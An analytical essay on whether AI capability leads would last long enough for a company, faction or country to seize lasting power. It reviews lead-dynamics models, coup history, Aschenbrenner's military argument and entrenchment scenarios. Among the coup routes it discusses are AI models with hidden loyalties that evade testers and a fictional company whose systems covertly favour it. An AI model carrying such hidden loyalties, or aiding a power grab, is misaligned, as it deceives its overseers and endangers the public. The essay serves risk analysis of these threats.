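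The calculation also measures something slightly different from *a*. It gives the amount by which the leader would pull further ahead each year, regardless of the size of its lead, whereas the model uses 0.50 as a proportion of the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model understates how fast the lead would grow when the gap is smaller than that and overstates it when the gap is larger. The overstatement matters a great deal in runs that end with a hundredfold gap.

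Sytsma says his results are not forecasts, and that one of his aims is to help people recognise which kind of feedback is operating. The distinction matters because the two kinds respond very differently to policy in his model. When the follower took strong measures to restrict the leader's chips and growth once the leader's income was five times its own, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the extreme cases with a negative *a*, but in only 12% of those with a positive one. Acting earlier helped in the cases with a positive *a*, but even the earliest action worked only about a quarter of the time.

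### A gap that settles

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes nearly the opposite assumption about followers. He studies whether the United States and China could agree to pause AI development. His model measures AI capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates the programming work in AI research, to 1, where it outperforms human scientists in every field.

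The follower moves up this scale through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, which by itself would halve the gap in six and a half months. At 15% a year, Sytsma's central estimate of diffusion, halving a gap takes 4.6 years. That is about eight times as long, though the comparison is rough because the two models measure capability differently.

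Learning from the leader gets slower as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. A leader that stopped with a six-month lead would therefore stay ahead for 12 months. This slowdown also keeps the follower from overtaking a leader that keeps advancing. If the leader advances steadily and the follower's own research is slower, the gap settles where learning from the leader makes up for the slower research. Its size is then the difference between their research speeds divided by 0.106.

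At the speeds Gan assumes for the start of the scenario, the gap would widen from about 6% of the scale to about 10% and stay there. The gap between American and Chinese models has similarly neither closed nor kept widening.

A lead can also lose value while its size stays the same. Gan assumes that the number of chips in use doubles every six months, even during a pause. On that assumption, a follower that secretly resumed work could catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12 after a one-year pause, and in 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

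But Gan's leader speeds up as it advances. At the top of the scale, its research goes ten times as fast as at the bottom for the same computing power, and its computing power also keeps growing. It covers the whole scale in 18 months, half of it in the last three. A follower that stayed exactly six months behind would be less than a third of the way up when the leader finished, and the gap between them would have grown from 6% of the scale to about 70%. So a fast rate of learning doesn't rule out the situation that worried Bostrom. It mainly makes a lead easier to lose if the leader slows down.

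Gan took several key assumptions, including the six-month lead and the 12 months to catch up, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating them. Neither he nor Sytsma has measured how fast AI capabilities spread between rivals, and their conclusions about long-run leads depend heavily on that speed.

### Abilities with a ceiling

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (July 2026) that whether a lead in an ability grows or disappears can depend on how we measure that ability. They compare a leading developer that keeps increasing its spending with one whose budget stays the same. Both improve as chips and algorithms get better, but the leader improves faster.

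If the ability has a ceiling, the follower eventually catches up. For example, no model can complete more than 100% of one-hour programming tasks, so once the leader is close to that, only the follower has much room to improve. The gap grows at first, then shrinks towards zero.

The longest task a model can complete half the time is a measure with no ceiling, and the leader's advantage on it can grow indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues prove that a gap on such a measure disappears only if the measure rises extremely slowly as developers add computing power, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Few of the measures people use for AI rise that slowly.

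Both measures can describe the same models. The difference between an expensive model and a cheap one will eventually look small to someone who checks an AI's code every hour, but it will keep looking large to someone who wants to hand over a month's work.

Chess is the clearest case of a ceiling that matters. It was once a surprise when a computer beat the world champion, but now any cheap phone can. The strongest chess programs are still improving, but they no longer have a lead over weaker ones at beating humans.

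Some dangerous abilities probably work like this. Once a model can reliably guide an amateur through making a particular weapon, a better model adds little, and developers with small budgets will eventually have a model that can do it too. Restrictions on a rival's chips would then delay the rival but wouldn't prevent it from catching up.

Contests between rivals are different because success depends on being better than the opponent. An AI that attacks computer networks has to beat defenders who are also improving, and a general has to beat another army. Fogelson and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover rewards that go to whoever is ahead, where the leader can keep winning even as its margin shrinks towards zero. Much of what governments fear from an AI lead involves contests like these, and a ceiling on the underlying ability gives them little protection until the follower has almost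 caught up.

The convergence also assumes that some improvements in chips and algorithms reach everyone. If leading companies keep most of their discoveries secret, as Kokotajlo imagined, followers still catch up on measures with a ceiling as long as some progress is shared, but they take longer. The theorem sets no limit on how long. Before followers catch up, the leader's advantage grows for a period that Fogelson and colleagues warn could be substantial.

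## Whether an AI lead would last long enough to seize lasting power

People who expect AI leads to erode often conclude that nobody could use one to take power permanently. They argue that a lead will last between a few months and a few years, and that seizing lasting power takes longer.

A single model's lead is short, but it is doubtful that a country's lead is. If an American model gains a particular ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of military network, the best Chinese models will probably have it too within six to nine months. A plan to seize power that depends on no foreign rival having that ability must finish by then. But a plan that only requires the country to stay a little ahead can take as long as its lead lasts, and nobody knows how long that will be.

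Whether an AI lead would last long enough for the leader to seize lasting power depends on what the leader wants. Dominating a market, taking over one's own country and dominating other countries all involve different opponents, and past attempts have taken anywhere from a day to decades.

### Dominating a market

A company that wants to dominate the AI market has to stay ahead of every company that could serve the same customers. The closest rivals of a leading American company are usually other American companies, which tend to catch up within weeks or months.

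Winning a market has taken much longer than a few months. IBM needed about nine years from its first computer to reach two-thirds of the American market, even though it already had most of the customers when it started. AT&T took 14 years, from 1907 to 1921, to go from about half of the telephone market to a legally protected monopoly. A few months with a better AI model therefore won't win most of the customers, especially since they can probably switch models more easily than IBM's customers could rewrite their programs.

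MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest two ways a leading company could turn a short lead into lasting power. It could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its temporary influence to shape regulation in its favour. A patent usually lasts 20 years, so a company whose AI made thousands of inventions during a nine-month lead could hold the patents on them long after its rivals had equally good AI.

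Such a company would still need courts to enforce its patents and a government that didn't force it to license them, as the American government forced AT&T to do in 1956. It could be extremely rich for a long time without any power over the officials it depended on.

### Taking over one's own country

Someone who wants to take over their own country has to overcome the domestic institutions that could stop them, usually the army, the police, the courts, the legislature and the press. Foreign AI laboratories are not among these, so if a Chinese model matched the best American one the day before a coup in Washington, that would not make Congress any safer.

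Coups can also be very quick. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile's human-led coup as its historical analogy for a sudden takeover by an AI system. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. His coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections six months earlier, up from 36% in 1970, but this growing support did not protect him once the military had turned against him.

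In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how even a minority of an army can carry out a coup. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them want to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects, the claim starts to look true. Some plotters call the generals to a meeting, tell them that everyone there has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone speaks up.

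Officers who dislike a new regime can't safely ask one another about it, so a tenth of an army could succeed in a coup even if most of the rest would have preferred the old government.

The belief can collapse just as quickly. In April 2002 Venezuelan officers removed President Hugo Chávez, but loyal troops and crowds of supporters returned him to office about two days later.

Elected leaders who remove the checks on their own power, which political scientists call an executive coup, usually take longer. Davidson's best example is also Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020. Chávez took office in 1999, so the process may have taken two decades. Hitler was much faster. He became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and 52 days later the German parliament gave his government the power to make laws without it. By mid-July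 Germany was a one-party state.

None of these people had better technology than foreign countries did. The plotters in Chile commanded an army, and Chávez and Hitler ran governments. The second premise is false for the fastest takeovers, which took much less than nine months. It is true of the slow ones, but those didn't need a technological lead.

### What AI would add to a coup

Davidson wrote a report on AI-enabled coups in 2025 with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. He starts from history that is fairly reassuring for rich democracies, where military coups almost never happen. Executive coups are rare too, but he thinks democracies are less robust to them and cites Hungary's gradual loss of checks and balances.

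He gives two reasons why AI would make an executive coup easier. A group that controlled very capable AI and kept it from its opponents would have an advantage in the political struggle. It would also need fewer people, because AI systems could do the jobs of soldiers and civil servants without objecting. A ruler today depends on these people, who may refuse an order or at least want a justification for it.

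The army is the extreme case. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be, so a president could hardly get their help in a coup. But Davidson thinks current law might allow military robots to be programmed to obey only the president. If only 10% of an automated army were secretly loyal to the plotters, and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the plotters could win.

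80,000 Hours describes how a group could gain control of military AI through the command structure, hidden loyalties or hacking. In a separate 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson adds a route he calls self-built hard power, in which a group creates its own armed force. The table shows whom the group would have to be ahead of in each of these routes and in the political one.

| Route | What the group needs | Whom it has to be ahead of |
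|---|---|---|
| Robots that obey the head of state | an army that the state has already automated | nobody |
| Hidden loyalties in an AI company's models | better AI than the people who test the models | testers at home |
| Hacking the army's AI systems | better hacking than the army's defenders can stop | the army and its suppliers |
| Self-built armed force | factories, materials and secrecy | the national army |
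| Political struggle | very capable AI that opponents lack | parties, courts and press at home |

A foreign laboratory's progress could help the people in the last column only if they could use its models, which they could in some cases. In 2026, open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, so an opposition party or a newspaper could download a model nearly as good as the government's. They would still need chips to run it, and the government could ban the model or cut off the chips. Even a group that had both could use the model to draft a legal challenge but not to cancel an order to a drone.

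Automating an army would take many years, but a government could buy the robots openly, for ordinary military reasons, without anyone planning a coup. Depending on how the robots were programmed, a president could later use them to seize power without having an AI lead over anyone.

The argument that a lead would be too short to seize lasting power works best against a group building a private army, because the group would need factories, which are hard to hide. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. AI could replace many of the people who might report such a project, but the project would still need buildings, electricity and deliveries.

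### Objections to the coup argument

One objection is that almost everyone would lose from such a takeover, including most people who are powerful now, so they should unite to prevent it. 80,000 Hours accepts this as a reason for optimism but replies that people may not see what is happening in time if AI progress is very fast or the plotters hide what they are doing. Singh's account of coups supports this reply. Officers who could have stopped a coup together have often failed to because none of them knew what the others thought.

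Another objection is that seizing one institution falls far short of controlling everything. 80,000 Hours agrees that no institution today, including the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how concentrated influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correcting it would fail. Davidson answers part of this for a national government, since soldiers' refusal to obey is one of those means and replacing soldiers with robots would remove it. He says less about how control of one country would lead to control of the world.

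There is little evidence that AI already has the abilities needed to seize power. Asked about it in a 2025 interview, Davidson mainly recalled studies of persuasion, including one in which AI accounts posted arguments on Reddit. Skill at winning arguments online falls far short of the ability to run a coup.

Precautions could also backfire. A leader who fears that opponents will use AI to seize power has a reason to put loyal allies in charge of the AI companies first, which would be a step towards a power grab of their own. It is also unclear when precautions would help most. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar says power grabs look like the most important route if the worry is a single person in charge, but she is unsure whether to intervene late, when the attempt is obvious, or early, when it still looks like a gradual erosion of checks.

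These objections make an AI-enabled coup less likely, but none of them depends on how quickly foreign laboratories catch up. The length of an AI lead matters much less for a domestic takeover than who controls the best models and which orders those models follow.

### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison

Someone who wants to dominate other countries has to be ahead of their armies as well as their laboratories. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a short lead would be enough. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, which he thinks would make a lead of one to three years as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

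Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war with better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead.

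He equates a lead of a few years with decades of normal military progress by assuming that AI could compress a century of that progress into less than a decade, which is at least ten times the normal speed. At exactly ten times, a three-year lead equals 30 years of normal progress, a two-year lead equals 20, and a one-year lead equals ten, which is half the smallest gap he gives for the Gulf War. A nine-month lead, the largest estimate for late 2026, equals seven and a half years. To fit 20 years of progress into nine months, military research would have to go about 27 times faster than it does now.

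Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be enough if AI improves very quickly. The leader might shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking them, or use small drones to threaten to kill its leaders. He adds that a few years' lead would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and missile defences could shoot down the remaining missiles.

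MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason why a short lead might matter more in future. If growth keeps speeding up, a country that stays a fixed time ahead of a follower on the same path will see its output grow relative to the follower's. Suppose the follower is always seven months behind. The leader's output is 2% higher if economies double every 20 years, 50% higher if they double every year, and more than 11 times the follower's if they double every two months.

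### Replies to Aschenbrenner

The Gulf War is a weaker comparison than it looks. The coalition spent more than five months moving its forces to the region and then bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. American factories had taken years to build the weapons. The coalition's crews were also much better trained, so technology doesn't explain the whole result.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it. A country leading in AI that tried to disarm a nuclear power would need to destroy almost every warhead at the first attempt, using methods it could never fully test. If the rival had 600 warheads and the attack destroyed 99% of them, the six left would be enough to destroy several cities. Few governments would accept that unless they believed waiting was more dangerous.

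Production takes time too. An AI might design a better missile interceptor in a week, but the design would not protect anyone until factories had built thousands of interceptors. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories and the leader's economy to far outgrow its rivals' within a decade. That would take longer than the one- to three-year lead he initially assumes, so this part of his argument works only if the lead grows or the follower can't use the same methods.

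Armed forces are slow to adopt technology that already exists. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security officials for *AI and International Security*, a paper by OpenAI staff. The officials often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, said that AI's effect on the military depends less on the technology than on how well the military absorbs it.

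But slow adoption can also hurt the defender. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster, producing a century's worth of progress by 2040. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, and detection science would already be 50 years ahead of what the navy would have expected at the end of that submarine's service. A country can't replace a fleet that quickly, so one that relied on hidden submarines could lose its deterrent long before it could build something else.

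A rival could act before the leader gained a lasting advantage. According to Pruet and colleagues, a country that is behind gains little by attacking if AI brings military benefits gradually, but it may prefer to attack the leader's AI programme first if the benefits come abruptly. Data centres and their power supplies are easier to sabotage than submarines because they are large and don't move. The more a government that is behind believes Aschenbrenner's argument, the more reason it has to strike before the leader is ready. Theft could also end the lead, and Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal the leading models.

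The leader's allies could also oppose it. American AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. An open bid for world domination would alarm Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as China.

Mateusz, who wrote about the US-China race for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that being much stronger is enough to seize lasting power, even without such resistance. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and in his view it failed in all three. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have resisted contact with outsiders, often violently.

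North Sentinel is weak evidence, as Mateusz partly admits, because no modern state has had much reason to subdue it. The three wars are better evidence, but only about countries that want to install a friendly government with losses their voters will accept. A ruler who wanted only to destroy a rival's weapons, or who didn't care how many people died, would have an easier task. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is limited in the same way, because an elected government held it and never seriously tried to use it for conquest.

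If the aim is to dominate other countries, the second premise is probably true at today's speed of research and production. It would become doubtful if AI sped up factories and armies as well as laboratories.

### Keeping power after the lead has gone

Another problem with the argument from short leads is that power often outlasts the advantage that won it. This happens when the winner uses the advantage to change the conditions that would otherwise cause it to lose power, a process called entrenchment.

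In Chile, the coup's main advantage was surprise, which lasted about a day. General Augusto Pinochet then ruled for many years, until 1990, but did not make his power permanent. His government's 1980 constitution is still in force, with many amendments, and voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023. But it also provided for the 1988 referendum in which 56% of voters refused him another term.

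Institutions can protect a company in the same way, as regulators protected AT&T for decades when others made better switches. 80,000 Hours describes how this might work with AI in a fictional scenario. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and its competitors follow within months. By then the American government has put all AI development under one council, and Apex has used its head start to get three of the nine seats and to supply the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes, and the president stops trying to block a merger that would give Apex and its partner control of 60% of the computing power for American AI systems. By 2035 they could take over completely but don't need to.

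In the scenario, Apex starts only months ahead of its competitors. Over the next six years, it gains most of its power from its place on the council and the government's dependence on it. Its better models also help, because less advanced ones can't detect that its systems favour Apex. Someone who judged the danger in 2029 by the size of Apex's lead might have thought the lead too small to matter. The scenario is fictional, so it doesn't show how likely this is.

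The most worrying kind of entrenchment involves armed force. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a dictator whose army and police are totally loyal robots that put down any uprising. Aschenbrenner adds mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection. Past dictators always depended on people who could turn against them, but he thinks superintelligence could remove almost every historical threat to a dictator's rule.

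Davidson gives Ghana as an example of how such threats worked. Its military government became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else, and the country could not run well without people's cooperation. Davidson says sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who refuse to cooperate.

Securing lasting power would take far longer than a coup. A ruler with a robot army would still need people to run farms, hospitals and power stations until machines could do those jobs too, which could take many years. During that time, strikes and quiet disobedience would still have some effect, though less if the ruler were willing to use the robots against strikers.

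Better surveillance may also help a dictator less than people assume. A reader's comment on the blog Programmable Mutter quotes a summary of unpublished research by E. Yang, which found that China's AI surveillance predicts political trouble poorly without other sources of data. Citizens hide the opinions that the government most wants to know, so the AI has little to learn from. This is weak evidence, but any system that learns from what frightened people say has this problem.

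Foreign rivals that catch up in AI can't easily undo a domestic takeover, because other countries seldom remove the government of a powerful state, especially one with nuclear weapons. It took a world war to end Hitler's rule. Power over other countries is easier to lose because it ends when a rival catches up. A country with a lead of a few months could prevent this only by using those months to stop the rival's AI programme, through sabotage, control of its chips or forced inspection, and then keeping it stopped.

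### Lead length beside seizure time

Suppose a faction in the government of the leading country plans to take it over. The country's AI is nine months ahead of its nearest foreign rival's, and the plan would take 18 months at today's speed. The simple argument implies that the faction fails, because the rival catches up halfway through the plan.

The answer changes if AI speeds up enough of the work. If AI makes a share *p* of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, an 18-month plan takes 18 × (1 − 0.9*p*) months. When *p* is 50%, the plan takes 9.9 months, slightly too long to fit into nine. It fits once *p* reaches about 56%.

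The same formula applies to a campaign against another country. Suppose the campaign takes five years, mostly to build new weapons in large numbers. That would be quick, since the United States took about four years to get from its first atomic bomb to the minimum number its air force had asked for.

| Plan | Time at today's speed | Lead | Share of the work that AI must make ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
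| Takeover at home | 18 months | 9 months | 56% |
| Domination abroad | 5 years | 9 months | 94% |
| Domination abroad | 5 years | 2 years | 67% |
| Domination abroad | 5 years | 3 years | 44% |

With a nine-month lead, nearly everything in the campaign abroad would have to speed up, including building factories and training troops, but with Aschenbrenner's three-year lead, less than half of it would.

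For the takeover at home, the speed-up may not matter. The 56% figure is based on the assumption that the faction's opponents get good AI when the foreign rival does. If the government can keep that AI from its own courts, army and opposition, the faction can take the full 18 months even though the rival gets good AI in the ninth. The faction may also need a lead for only the last month, if it spends the first 17 on appointments and on buying military robots, which don't require one.
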